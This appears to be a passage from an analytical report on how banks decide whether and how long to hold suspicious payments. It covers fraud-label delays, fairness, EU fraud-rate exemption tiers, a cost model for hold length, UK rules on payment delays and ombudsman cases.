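A payment's amount is a useful sign of fraud but a poor measure of harm. When Zeimarani and colleagues removed the features based on amount, the share of victims' money that their system flagged or blocked fell from 88% to 66%. But £800 may be a month's income for one customer and a weekend's spending for another, and a model given only the payment details cannot distinguish these cases. Counting frauds without considering their value can also mislead. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) measures errors by both number and value. If a bank releases 999 honest payments of £20 and one fraudulent payment of £20,000, its error rate is 0.1% by number and 50% by value.

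Honest customers sometimes behave like fraudsters. Some of the legitimate histories that Han and colleagues examined resembled card-switching fraud. A shopper who tries a second card after the first one fails leaves much the same record as a thief trying one stolen card after another. The UK regulator likewise distinguishes an unusual payment from a suspicious one.

Fraudsters also behave like honest customers. Han and colleagues describe "account warming", in which a fraudster builds up a long record of routine payments before misusing the account. Such a record normally lowers the risk score, so it conceals the fraud. In APP fraud, the victim makes the payment, so most payer-side features look normal without any such preparation.

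A short history can also make a payment look riskier than it is. In Ant International's tests on payments to small and medium-sized merchants, 77% of payments came from users with no recorded history, but these accounted for only about 14% of the risk. Payments from users with a history were roughly 20 times as likely to be fraudulent. Fixed rules for new bank accounts and new sellers are based on the opposite assumption. That assumption may be right for depositors and sellers, but a bank should check it against its own data before making every newcomer wait.

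### Late labels and changing fraud

Fraud labels can take months to arrive. Han and colleagues studied payments from April and May 2026 and found that, of the frauds reported by late October, only 65.5% had been reported within 30 days and 93.9% within 90. If a bank calibrated its scores on month-old payments with similar delays, payments with a true fraud risk of 3% would appear to have a risk of 2%. These figures exclude frauds that nobody ever reports.

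Nobody reports that a payment was genuine, so banks mostly learn this when a fixed period has passed, as *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) explains. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) estimates that the wait between suspecting a problem with a model and confirming it can exceed six months, and warns that fraudsters exploit this delay.

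Some payments are never labelled as fraudulent or legitimate because the bank intervened. A blocked payment cannot lead to a chargeback, so the bank does not find out whether it was right to block it. The same is true when a customer cancels during a hold without explaining why. If the bank records every cancellation as fraud, it will train the next model to repeat the current one's mistakes.

Fraud changes over time, a problem known as drift. *Turning the Tables* (2022) presents data on applications to open accounts at a large bank, where the monthly fraud rate varied between 0.85% and 1.5%. A score calibrated in the month with the lowest rate would have put the average risk in the month with the highest rate at little more than half its true level. In Brazil, the monthly number of accepted Pix complaints was 11% lower in February to April 2026 than the 2025 average, while the average amount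 was 14% higher. The simulator, set up to match 2025, did not reproduce the shift. New recovery rules took effect in the same months, so the complaints may have changed more than the fraud did.

Training on older data does not necessarily improve a risk score. Ostroukhov and colleagues limited Revolut's training data to 25 months, partly because older records reflect products and habits that no longer exist.

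### Customers who wait more often

The same average false-alarm rate can hide very different delays for individual customers. Suppose each customer makes 120 payments a year and the bank wrongly flags 0.5% of honest payments. If the alarms were spread evenly, each customer would face one about every 20 months. If they all fell on the same 5% of customers, those customers would each face one a month. Some concentration is likely, because features such as a new payee or an irregular income recur for the same customers.

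Researchers usually test for unequal treatment by comparing false-alarm rates between groups. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) applies this test, called predictive equality, to more than 500,000 applications for bank accounts. *FairGBM* (2022) uses similar data from a large European bank, where the fraud rate varied with the applicant's age. It limits wrong refusals to 5% of legitimate applicants and tries to equalise the rate across age groups. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) also compares the share of fraud that goes undetected in each group. These studies concern refused account applications, so they are only indirect evidence about delayed payments.

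Calibrated scores can still lead a bank to delay honest payments more often in one group than in another. Suppose two groups each make 10,000 payments, with perfectly calibrated scores of either 1% or 20%. In the first group 1,000 payments score 20%, and in the second 200 do. If the bank holds every payment that scores 20%, it delays 8.2% of the honest payments in the first group and 1.6% in the second. To equalise these rates, the bank would have to use different cut-offs for the two groups, accept more fraud, or find features that separate honest payments from fraudulent ones in the first group.

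The imbalance can also reinforce itself. If staff investigate one group's payments more often, they will find more of the fraud in them, and the next model will train on labels that exaggerate the difference in fraud rates between groups.

### Better data and deliberate tests

The most promising remedy is more information about the payee. When Zeimarani and colleagues removed the directory's payment counts for receiving accounts, the share of victims' money that their system flagged or blocked fell from 88% to 43%, and the share of flagged payments that came from victims fell from 6.3% to 2.8%. Yet the standard measure of overall ranking improved from 0.94 to 0.99 out of 1. That measure covers millions of ordinary payments, but a bank acts only on the few with the highest risk scores.

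Combining evidence about the payer and the receiving account can turn two weak signals into a strong one. Suppose again that 1 payment in 10,000 is fraudulent. The payer's behaviour is 50 times as common in frauds as in honest payments, which alone implies a fraud probability of about 0.5%. The receiving account's record is 40 times as common in frauds, which alone implies about 0.4%. If the two signals are independent, together they imply about 17%.

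Sharing such information requires competitors to cooperate. The RBI is working on a prototype platform that would send the payer's bank a risk score for the payee before each payment. In *Project Hertha*, an experiment by the Bank for International Settlements, analysis of data from a whole payment system helped banks find 12% more illicit accounts. The experiment used synthetic data, so the gain in practice could be smaller. Five large Australian banks already exchange behavioural signals in real time, according to Biometric Update's *Real time intelligence sharing reveals millions in attempted bank fraud*. Their network found more than $60 million of attempted fraud in the third quarter of 2025, but this figure is hard to judge without the number of false alarms.

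Banks can also collect better labels by deliberately letting some suspicious payments through. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* describes how Stripe added randomness to its decisions for this purpose. Suppose a bank releases a random 5% of the 5,080 flagged payments in the earlier example. About 254 go through, including four frauds. Each released payment represents 20 flagged ones, so the bank can estimate that about 80 of its flags were right. However, it might have stopped those four frauds if it had not released the payments.

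This kind of learning is easier with a hold than with a refusal, because the bank can release a held payment after its checks and wait to see whether anyone complains. But staff release the payments that look safest, so released holds are not a random sample, and the bank still needs some random checks.

Deng proposes regular random audits and proves that past labels alone can never establish today's risk, because the same labels are consistent with all of today's released payments being honest and with all of them being fraudulent. A bank therefore has to assume some limit on how fast fraud can change. Deng's method adds a safety margin that grows with the age of the evidence, and leaves decisions to staff where the evidence is insufficient.

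The audits have to be large. If 3,000 randomly chosen payments contain no fraud, the bank can be 95% confident only that the fraud rate is below about 0.1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, the bank needs about 30,000 payments with no fraud.

### Europe's fraud-rate table

European payment law treats payment providers more leniently if they have had less fraud. Providers must normally apply strong customer authentication, which requires at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. A provider can skip this for a remote payment it considers low-risk, but only up to an amount that depends on its fraud rate. Although the rule governs identity checks rather than payment delays, it is a working example of tiers based on actual fraud.

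The limits come from the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017):

| Largest exempt payment | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |

Suppose a provider handles €1 billion of remote card payments in a quarter and €500,000 of that is fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.05%, so it can exempt card payments of up to €250. If fraud rose to €700,000, the rate would be 0.07% and the limit would fall to €100. To exempt a payment, the provider must also analyse it in real time and find no warning signs, such as abnormal spending. The European Banking Authority has confirmed that only the provider applying the exemption needs a low enough fraud rate.

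The regulation's chapter on *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication* defines the fraud rate as the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of that type. Recovered money still counts as fraud. When the rules were in draft, Consult Hyperion's *PSD2 risk and reward* (2017) pointed out that a provider could suffer many small frauds and still qualify for the exemption. One fraud of €50,000 adds as much to the rate as a thousand frauds of €50. The paper also noted that a provider would lose the exemption only after exceeding the limit for two consecutive quarters, which protects it from one bad quarter but leaves customers exposed for longer.

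A bank could run its holds the same way, releasing payments of up to £500 immediately while fraud stayed below a set rate and lowering the limit when fraud rose. But it should measure fraud separately among the payments it releases immediately. The European rate combines exempt payments with fully checked ones, so low fraud among the checked payments can hide high fraud among the exempt ones.

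## Calculating how long a hold should last

A bank can use a fraud rate to decide which payments to release at once, but not how long to hold the others. To decide that, it has to compare the loss that another hour of waiting is likely to prevent with the harm the extra hour does to honest customers. The model below makes this comparison for one payment at a time. It is an illustration with invented values, not any bank's actual method.

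### A simple model

The model uses five quantities:

- p is the probability that the payment is bad.
- L is the loss if a bad payment goes through.
- r is the share of bad payments that a long enough hold would catch. Here it is 0.6.
- λ (lambda) is the hourly rate at which the bank catches them. Here it is 0.5, which means two hours on average.
- c is the cost of delaying an honest payment by an hour. Here it is £1.

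A hold of t hours catches a share r(1 − e^(−λt)) of bad payments. The expected cost is the loss on the bad payments that the bank misses, plus the cost of delay if the payment is honest:

Expected cost = pL(1 − r(1 − e^(−λt))) + (1 − p)ct

Each extra hour catches fewer bad payments than the one before, while the cost of delay grows steadily. At time t, waiting saves pLrλe^(−λt) per hour and costs (1 − p)c per hour. The hold should end when the two are equal, which gives:

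t* = (1/λ) ln[pLrλ / ((1 − p)c)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the value in brackets is 1 or less, even the first minute of a hold costs more than it saves, so the bank should not hold the payment.

A £5,000 payment with a 1% chance of being bad has an expected loss of £50. At first, waiting saves £15 an hour and costs 99p an hour. After 5.4 hours, the saving has fallen to 99p an hour, the same as the cost, so the bank should release the payment.

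| Probability | Amount | Best hold | Expected cost without a hold | Expected cost with the best hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £50,000 | 10.0 hours | £500 | £212 |
| 1% | £5,000 | 5.4 hours | £50 | £27.36 |
| 0.1% | £5,000 | 0.8 hours | £5 | £4.81 |
| 0.1% | £500 | None | £0.50 | £0.50 |

### Higher stakes and longer holds

The best hold grows with the logarithm of the amount at stake. Ten times the loss adds 4.6 hours, whether the amount rises from £5,000 to £50,000 or from £50,000 to £500,000. So an estimate of L, c or p that is wrong by a factor of two changes the hold by only 1.4 hours, although p can be wrong by far more than that if it comes from an uncalibrated score.

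Blockchain designers have arrived at a similar relationship. A rollup processes transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and posts the results there, and anyone can challenge a false result during a dispute period. *Optimistic and Validity Rollups* (2022) calculates the expected theft by multiplying the money at risk by an attacker's chance of suppressing every challenge, which falls exponentially with time. If the attacker has a 99% chance of suppressing challenges in each 12-second block and a million ether is at stake, the expected theft after six hours is about 0.014 ether. With ten times as much at stake, the dispute period would need to be only about 46 minutes longer to keep the expected theft the same.

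### Payments that should not wait

With the values used here, the bank should hold a payment only if its expected loss exceeds about £3.33. In a paper for the Treasury, UK Finance put the share of Faster Payments that turned out to be APP scams in 2021 at 1 in 10,188. At that average risk, a bank following the model would immediately release any payment below about £34,000. It would therefore need a specific reason to suspect an ordinary £2,000 payment before holding it.

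*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar rule for deciding whether to intervene. The bank should act when the probability of fraud exceeds the fixed cost of an investigation divided by the amount of the transfer. If contacting the customer costs €10, the bank should stop a €1,000 transfer whenever the probability of fraud is above 1%, even if the transfer is probably honest. The paper's model leaves out time and assumes that intervening always prevents the loss, whereas the hold model includes a cost for each hour of delay and allows for the bank missing some frauds.

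If staff review every held payment, each hold also has a fixed cost. The 0.8-hour hold in the table saves only 19p, less than any review would cost. If each review costs £5 in staff time, a hold is worthwhile only when the expected loss is above about £17, and the shortest worthwhile hold lasts more than three hours.

When payments are very small, reviewing them can cost more than the money it protects. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) tests fraud detection on payments made by AI agents, where the median payment was $0.007. With human reviews at an assumed $1 each, it cost $138 to protect $18 of payments. If the median payment had been $0.50, the cost would have been about 30% of the amount protected.

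### When delay costs more for larger payments

The formula above assumes that an hour's delay costs £1 whatever the amount, but a late house deposit usually does more harm than a late birthday present. Suppose instead that an hour's delay costs 0.02% of the payment, which is still £1 on £5,000. The amount then cancels out of the comparison, so any payment with a 1% chance of being bad should wait 5.4 hours, and any payment with a 0.1% chance should wait 0.8 hours.

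The real cost of delay probably lies between these cases. If delay costs £1 plus 0.02% of the amount for each hour, the best hold at a 1% risk is 4.1 hours for £5,000 and 5.2 hours for £50,000, and it never exceeds 5.4 hours however large the payment. Whether large payments deserve much longer holds therefore depends on a cost that nobody has measured well. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study of British anti-fraud rules, could not estimate the scale of the disruption because payment firms supplied no comparable figures on holds, false alarms or delayed honest payments. It reported particular concern about businesses, for which a delay can disrupt payroll, supplies or a property purchase.

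### What a quiet hold reveals

If a hold passes without an alarm, the payment is more likely to be honest. The updated probability that it is bad is:

p(t) = pS / (pS + 1 − p), where S = 1 − r(1 − e^(−λt))

The probability that the £5,000 payment is bad falls from 1% to 0.77% after an hour and 0.44% after 5.4 hours. It never falls below 0.40%, because 40% of bad payments raise no alarm however long the bank waits. The bank releases the payment after 5.4 hours, without proof that it is honest, because the chance that it is bad and that more waiting would reveal it has dropped from 0.6% to 0.04%.

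When recalculating during a hold, a bank can easily make the mistake of updating the probability of fraud but not r. If it enters the new probability of 0.44% and leaves r at 0.6, the formula gives another 3.8 hours. But the remaining frauds are mostly undetectable, so r has fallen to about 0.09, and the bank should release the payment now.

Having no reported problems is also evidence that a payment is good only if someone is checking. If active checks caught bad payments in half an hour on average, an hour without a reported problem would lower the probability that the payment is bad to 0.48%, and the best hold would be only 2.1 hours.

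Early release helps even more when staff can clear honest payments, for example by confirming an invoice with the builder. If they clear honest payments after an hour on average, a 5.4-hour limit delays an honest customer by only about one hour, so the bank can set a longer maximum. A long wait also now makes a payment more likely to be bad, not less, because most honest payments have already left the queue. If staff never clear a bad payment by mistake, a payment still waiting after three hours has nearly a 10% chance of being bad.

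### How much a few tiers lose

A bank could calculate a separate hold for every payment, but customers and staff find a few fixed lengths easier to understand. Rounding to one of these lengths adds little cost. With the values used here, a hold that is two hours too long costs about 70p more than the best one, and a hold that is two hours too short costs about £1.40 more. If the error is four hours, the extra costs are about £2.20 and £8.70. Because holds that are too short cost more, a bank that is unsure between two tiers should choose the longer one.

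Suppose the bank can choose only between no hold, a four-hour hold and a 12-hour hold. Holding the £5,000 payment at 1% risk for four hours achieves 97% of the saving from its ideal hold. Holding the £50,000 payment for 12 hours achieves more than 99%. The £5,000 payment at 0.1% risk is not held, which saves 19p less than its ideal hold would.

### How quickly banks catch fraud

The rate λ matters more than the other inputs, and the evidence on it varies widely. According to UK Finance, one firm willing to hold payments beyond the next day resolved 92% of its confirmed scams on the same day. A rate of 0.5 per hour would reach 92% in five hours, so it is plausible for a bank that contacts customers during the working day. However, the 92% covers only scams that the firm recognised, so it can't be used to estimate r. The closest published figures for r are assumptions in Zeimarani and colleagues'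 Pix simulator. The simulated analysts stop 85% of account takeovers, 55% of social-engineering scams, and about 61% of frauds across the simulated mix.

Fraud takes far longer to come to light without active checks. At one large British bank in 2021, customers took an average of 5.6 days to report scams by people posing as police or bank staff, and 53 days to report investment scams. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) found that a real card-fraud system blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. The one-day figure corresponds to a rate of about 0.015 an hour, less than a thirtieth of the model's rate.

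As detection slows, the best hold first lengthens and then drops to zero. For the £5,000 payment at 1% risk, it rises from 2.1 hours at a detection rate of 2 per hour to about 11 hours at a rate of 0.09. Below a rate of 0.033, or an average detection time of 30 hours, the best hold is zero because each hour of delay catches too little fraud. If an investment scam came to light only after 53 days on average, a payment with a 1% risk would have to exceed £210,000 to justify any hold under the model. A bank that wants to stop such scams has to question the customer, because waiting for a report would take too long.

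A single rate can also combine two very different groups of victims. Zeimarani and colleagues assume that 35% of victims react in a median of 20 minutes and the rest in a median of 120 hours. If each group has a constant rate and every victim eventually reports, the best hold at 1% risk is 1.8 hours for £5,000 and 3.1 hours for £20,000, but about 111 hours for £50,000. After the quick reports arrive, the bank either releases the payment or waits days for the slow ones. The logarithmic rule fails here, and two widely separated tiers would suit these victims better than a smooth scale.

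### Nights, queues and deadlines

The model also assumes that detection continues at the same rate around the clock. Suppose a customer sends £5,000 at 10pm and nobody will check the payment until 8am. At 1% risk, a 5.4-hour hold would end before anyone arrived and catch nothing, but it is still worth holding the payment overnight and for 5.4 hours the next morning. At 0.5% risk, the payment would merit a four-hour hold by day, but at night the bank should release it at once, because ten idle hours would cost more than the morning's checks would save. A delay may cost less while the customer is asleep, which would strengthen the case for waiting.

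Staff shortages have a similar effect. In Brazil, a bank may hold a suspicious Pix payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. In the simulator, any payment that nobody reviews in time goes through. With analysts spread evenly over the day, 52% of held payments went through unreviewed under one policy. Scheduling the same staff hours to match the flow of payments reduced this to 2%. With that schedule but half the staff, it was 77%.

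Each hold therefore slows the review of others, which the simple formula ignores. Zeimarani and colleagues simulated a fixed rule, which also blocked the riskiest payments, and a flexible rule that held fewer payments as the queue grew. With six analysts, victims lost 12% of the money under the fixed rule and 22% under the flexible one. With three analysts, they lost about 32% and 31%. The simulator counts stolen money and the harm from wrongly refused payments, but not the harm from each hour of delay. Zeimarani and colleagues leave the question of which policy is best to a companion paper.

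A legal limit or a customer's deadline can cut a hold short. If the law allows less time than t*, the bank should normally use all the time allowed, provided someone can check the payment in that time. A customer may have a deadline of their own, such as having to complete a house purchase within three hours. For a £50,000 payment at 1% risk, ending the hold after three hours instead of ten raises the expected cost by about £58. The bank should therefore release the payment on time if missing the deadline would cost an honest buyer more than about £59.

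*ActWithin* (2026) models batches of payments that someone else prepares for the payer. It separates payments that can wait for reliable evidence from those that must settle before it arrives. In the model, checking the payments that can wait removes the risk of wrong payments among them, if the check is done in time. No hold can help with the payments that must settle sooner, so the payer has to limit how many payments can change or how much money the changes involve.

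### Offenders who wait

Fraudsters can respond to a hold by preparing the victim for it. If this coaching lowers r from 0.6 to 0.2, the best hold for the £5,000 payment falls from 5.4 to 3.2 hours. A longer hold is therefore the wrong response to more patient offenders, unless the bank also uses the extra time for better checks.

Waiting might still deter offenders by costing them money, an effect the formula leaves out. UK Finance argued that delays would make Britain a less attractive target. But this deterrence needs much longer holds. In Bitcoin, a seller waits for several confirmations, each a new block added to the chain, to be sure that the buyer cannot reverse a payment. *Analysis of Hashrate-Based Double Spending* (2014) shows that the number of confirmations needed normally grows with the logarithm of the payment. When the attacker's expense is the only protection, the number grows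 in direct proportion to the payment. If keeping a victim under control costs a fraudster £50 an hour, a £5,000 theft stops being profitable only after 100 hours, and a £50,000 theft after 1,000.

*Fraud Risk Mitigation in Real-Time Payments* (Mayo, Grabill and Wellman, 2024) models banks' response to fraud as a game between four banks and a fraudster who impersonates their customers. Each bank chose the largest payment it would send instantly and how much to spend on detecting fraud in instant payments. Larger payments could still go through a slower system with better detection. Banks that weren't liable for instant-payment fraud set no limit and spent nothing on detection. Fully liable banks were likely to use both limits and detection, and the fraudster then began to attempt slow payments too. The fraudster stole less but attacked more customers, up to 80% of them.

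This is evidence that speed limits work best alongside detection, though the researchers assumed that slower payments allow more accurate checks. They also modelled account intruders, who cannot coach the customer through a delay. The results do not give a best hold length, because the slower system's delay was fixed and the banks in the game chose only which payments were instant.

### How designers choose lengths in practice

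Some designers base the hold on the worst case instead of the expected cost. *AGNT2* (2026), which proposes a blockchain system for AI agents, adds up the time an honest monitor needs to fetch the data, recompute the result, and prepare and submit a challenge. The total is 8 to 12 minutes, and it sets the challenge window at an hour to allow for outages. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), the major Ethereum rollups chose about seven days to guard against an attacker powerful enough to control which blocks the network accepts. This approach needs no estimate of p or c, which helps when the stakes are enormous and attacks are rare. For ordinary payments, it would hold every payment for as long as the slowest investigation takes.

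Liquidity can also affect how long a payment should be delayed. *Settlement Speed and Financial Stability*, a study of payment networks, finds that faster settlement makes crises less likely but more severe, and that the best speed depends on the network and on how much cash its members have available. These results concern defaults by network members, so they can't be used to calculate how long a fraud hold should last.

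Britain chose its legal limit without an analysis of how the amount of fraud prevented changes with the length of a hold. The Treasury asked UK Finance for that analysis, but the trade body replied with resolution times and case studies. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which reviews the government's impact assessments, noted in *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) that the official assessment compared the proposed three extra business days only with doing nothing. It suggested discussing other lengths and testing the key assumptions. During the RPC's review, officials corrected a spreadsheet error in the number of payments that would trigger alerts, which explained most of the fall in the estimated annual benefit to business from £33.1 million to £9.3 million.

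## What a bank does while a payment is held

Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days. Within that limit, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017), as amended by the Treasury, allow a hold to last only as long as the bank needs to find out whether it should send the money.

Money must normally reach the payee's bank by the end of the next business day. A bank that receives an order on Monday has until the end of Tuesday, although it usually sends the money within seconds. To wait longer, it must establish reasonable grounds by the end of Tuesday to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It must also notify the payer by then. It then has until the end of Friday to make enquiries and decide whether to send the money. If the order arrives on a Thursday, the limit is the following Wednesday, because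 only business days count.

In effect, the British hold has two stages. Under the deadline for ordinary payments, a bank can take up to a day and a half without any grounds for suspicion. It needs reasonable grounds for suspicion only to use the three extra business days.

The power covers sterling payments within the UK that the payer initiates. It does not cover card payments, international transfers or paper orders. Larger businesses can agree with their bank that the power will not apply to them, but consumers, charities and the smallest firms cannot. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) notes that the smallest firms would probably lack the bargaining power to negotiate such terms.

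### Grounds for suspicion

According to the FCA, reasonable grounds need an objective basis in fact, so a bank needs more than speculation but does not have to know that a fraud has taken place. The suspicion must concern someone other than the payer because the power exists to protect payers. A bank that suspects its own customer has to rely on money-laundering law instead.

In September 2024 the regulator consulted on draft guidance, *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024), which listed risk factors. These included a payment that did not fit the payer's usual spending and was their first to that payee, a payee's name that did not match the account, and a receiving account that quickly passed money on. The list also included a payer who would not explain what checks they had made, and signs of common frauds such as romance and investment scams.

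Most respondents who commented on the list wanted the FCA to change or remove it. They said it left out important types of fraud and would soon be out of date. They also feared that banks would feel obliged to delay any payment that showed a listed factor, even though the law lets them decide. Others wanted to keep the list because they thought it would protect legitimate payments, particularly in open banking, where a customer pays a shop through an outside app connected to her bank account. The FCA removed the list. Banks must now consider the circumstances of each payment, along with their own intelligence and current information about fraud.

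The critics were probably right that banks would have treated the listed factors as triggers. Several of them also fit legitimate payments, such as a deposit to a new landlord. But without a list, honest customers cannot tell in advance which payments their bank is likely to delay, so they depend more on its explanation afterwards.

The final guidance also says that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious. Even customers with regular habits sometimes make unusual payments, and many people have good reasons for erratic ones. An unusual payment therefore justifies only an initial enquiry. This matters because most payments that a risk score flags are false alarms.

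Suppose a customer who rarely sends more than £200 tries to pay a builder £3,000. The amount is a reason to call her. If she says the builder emailed new account details that morning and has not answered his phone since, the bank has a specific reason to suspect this payment. If she says she has just visited his yard and copied the details from his invoice, the bank should probably release the payment.

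### Notice and enquiries

The bank must tell the payer that it has delayed the payment, why, and what it needs from her. The FCA expects the notice to explain the risk and the grounds for suspicion, even if the bank has no questions for her. The bank should not send a notice if its enquiries lead it to suspect that the payer is complicit, or if sending one would be unlawful, for example because it would tip off a suspect.

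Giving a victim a specific reason for the hold can help change her mind. "Another customer has reported this account" is a fact she can weigh against the fraudster's story, unlike a vague mention of "security checks". However, she may pass the reason on to the fraudster, who can then prepare an answer.

The bank can use the extra days only to contact the payer or others who can help it decide whether to make the payment, such as the police, the payee's bank or the firm behind an open banking app. In its draft guidance, the FCA said the payer's and payee's banks "should share" information about delayed payments. Respondents said there was no legal framework or common platform for doing this when a customer submits a payment, and the final version only encourages it.

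Delays can also cause problems for open banking payments, which customers make through an outside app. A shop that has not received the money may assume that the customer cancelled and keep the goods, and the money may then arrive days later. The app cannot cancel the order in the meantime. The FCA decided not to make banks notify the app's provider of a delay, but said it would consider the issue in its wider work on open banking.

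### Release or refusal

A bank must make the payment once it has established that it should, and the FCA does not allow a policy of always waiting until the end of the fourth business day. When banks asked what to do if they were still suspicious by then but had found no further evidence, the FCA replied that a delay does not change the grounds for refusing a payment. A bank can refuse if the payment would be unlawful or if the account's terms allow it to, and it must notify the payer of a refusal by the end of that day.

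The bank must therefore decide by the deadline, which is hardest when the payer insists that everything is fine. By then the bank may have no new evidence, and the customer may be angrier. Respondents asked the FCA to confirm that banks could also use the time to try to talk the payer out of the payment, and the FCA agreed that the regulations do not prevent this.

### Who pays for the delay

The bank must cover any interest and charges its customer incurs because of a hold, whether or not it eventually sends the money. If the delay makes her late with a credit card bill, for example, the bank pays the late fee and the interest. It does not owe her the profit she would have made on an investment.

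Several firms had asked whether they would be liable for such profits. HM Treasury answered that they would be liable only for interest and charges, as under the existing rule for payments that banks send late. It also said this liability would encourage banks to use the power carefully.

The Treasury did not explain why it drew the line there, but there are practical reasons to do so. A late fee appears on a statement, but working out a lost profit means guessing what the customer would have bought and when she would have sold it. If banks had to cover lost profits, customers would also claim when prices rose during a hold and say nothing about the losses they avoided when prices fell. The largest claims would be on investment payments, so banks might become reluctant to hold them, even though these are the payments on which victims of APP fraud lose the most.

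A customer whose payment is held may claim a large loss. In a New Zealand case, the Banking Ombudsman's *Customer's instruction did not release bank from obligation to check crypto-currency payment* (2025), a customer told his bank that he was about to spend $20,000 on cryptocurrency, but its fraud system stopped the payment anyway. He said that missing the best moment to buy had cost him $9,000, or 45% of the payment.

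Limited liability can also give a bank reason to hold payments for too long, because the bank bears much of the loss from fraud while honest customers bear most of the harm from delays. Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims of APP fraud on Faster Payments up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half, as Frontier Economics explain. Suppose the sending bank in the earlier model bears half of the fraud loss but only a tenth of the cost of delay. For a £5,000 payment at 1% risk, the best hold for the bank would be 8.7 hours, compared with 5.4 hours when the model counts all the costs.

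### The $500,000 gold purchase

Another New Zealand case shows how a hold can harm an honest customer. One Friday afternoon in January 2025, a man the ombudsman calls Antonio asked his bank to pay NZ$500,000 for gold. The bank asked for signed instructions, which he sent immediately, and then refused to act on them. According to the Banking Ombudsman's *Bank entitled to delay acting on customer's instructions over fraud concerns* (2026), the bank was worried about the amount, the high risk of investing in gold and a scam Antonio had fallen for a week earlier.

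The bank did not tell him any of this at the time. He called several times over the weekend, but the bank did not clearly explain its concerns or say what evidence would settle them until Monday. He sent the evidence promptly, and when he had heard nothing by the next day, he paid another way. Exchange rates had moved during the four days, and the gold cost him an extra $5,000. The bank offered him $1,000 for poor service and $500 for lost interest.

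The ombudsman did not uphold Antonio's complaint. The bank's suspicion was reasonable, so it did not have to compensate him for the exchange rate, although its service had been neither prompt nor efficient. He accepted the bank's full offer of $1,500.

The suspicion is easy to defend. If a hold catches 60% of scams, as in the earlier model, and delaying an honest buyer costs $5,000, the hold is worthwhile whenever the chance of a scam is above about 1.6%. The chance could well be higher than that for a large gold purchase by someone who had been scammed the week before. The $5,000 probably overstates the expected cost, since the exchange rate could just as easily have moved in his favour.

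The bank's silence is harder to defend. He answered its questions promptly once he knew what they were, so the bank could have had the evidence on Friday or Saturday. A British-style deadline of the end of the next business day might not have helped, because after a Friday that would be Monday. Only the duty to notify the payer "as soon as possible" would have required the bank to act sooner.

In Scoop's *Fraud Check Delays Well Worth The Inconvenience, Says Banking Ombudsman*, the ombudsman, Nicola Sladden, called such delays "a small price to pay" for avoiding a scam. That is true for customers as a whole, but Antonio was inconvenienced even though he was not being scammed. He also got around the hold by paying another way, which a determined scam victim could have done too.

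### How often banks use the power

Before the British power took effect, officials estimated that between 0.04% and 0.24% of payments, or 2.7 million to 16.4 million, would raise a potential fraud alert, according to the RPC. Their best estimate was 0.12%. They did not forecast how many of these payments banks would hold. HM Treasury expected a net benefit of between £38.5 million and £231 million over ten years. This range is as wide as the one for alerts, about sixfold, because the estimated benefit rises in proportion to the number of alerts.

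There are no official figures to check these estimates against. In June 2026, the Treasury was asked in Parliament how often banks had used the power in 2025 and how much fraud they had stopped. Rachel Blake (2026), in *Payments*, answered that the Treasury discusses the policy with the FCA but does not collect data on it.

The data should exist, because the FCA expects each bank to record the grounds for every delay, its length, the value of the payment, whether the bank completed or refused it, and whether the payer was vulnerable. The FCA planned to start with voluntary reporting by banks and consult later about permanent reporting. The RPC had rated the monitoring plan as weak before the law took effect, partly because the plan did not specify what data officials would collect or how they would use it.

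Even complete records would not give an exact count of false alarms. The FCA proposed to count payments that banks delayed and then completed, but these would include payments by fraud victims who talked the bank into releasing the money. Some of those victims would not report the fraud for weeks or months.

Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026) found that comparable APP losses on Faster Payments were about 21% lower between October 2024 and June 2025 than between April and December 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The evaluation attributes this mainly to the reimbursement rule, because losses fell most at the firms with the most fraud to prevent. The power to hold payments took effect only 23 days after that rule, and the evaluation did not cover it, so the fall in losses does not show whether holds helped.

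The evaluation also does not support conclusions about long-running scams, because victims had not yet reported many of them when the researchers collected their data. Banks most wanted extra time for these scams. The figures are not directly comparable with UK Finance's count, which shows APP losses rising in 2025, because Frontier Economics date each scam by when the victim paid.

### Victims who reassure the bank

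HM Treasury wanted the extra days to help banks "break the spell" of the fraudster. The FCA's *Combating romance fraud* (2025) provides some of the best evidence of how hard this is. It reviewed 60 confirmed cases at six firms, with losses ranging from £100 to £428,249. In 42% of the cases, the victim misled the bank about the payment. Some said they had met the fraudster in person or described a long relationship, and one supplied fabricated documents.

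The review covered only cases in which the victim lost money, so it cannot show how often a bank's questions work. It may also overstate how many victims lie. Suppose banks question 100 victims, of whom 30 lie and 70 tell the truth, and stop a fifth of the payments by those who lie and half of the rest. Of the 59 victims who lose money, 24 will have lied, or 41%. But the 60 cases also include some in which the bank missed suspicious payments, so the share who lied among victims the bank questioned could be higher than 42%.

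The cases do show what sometimes works. One victim tried to make five payments to the same new payee in a day, and the bank held the last two for review, which prevented further losses. In other cases, staff gave victims something they could check for themselves. At another firm, a staff member gave a victim case studies of romance scams and asked her to compare them with her own experience. When the bank called again later, she confirmed that she had become suspicious. Other staff helped victims run image searches that disproved the fraudster's story.

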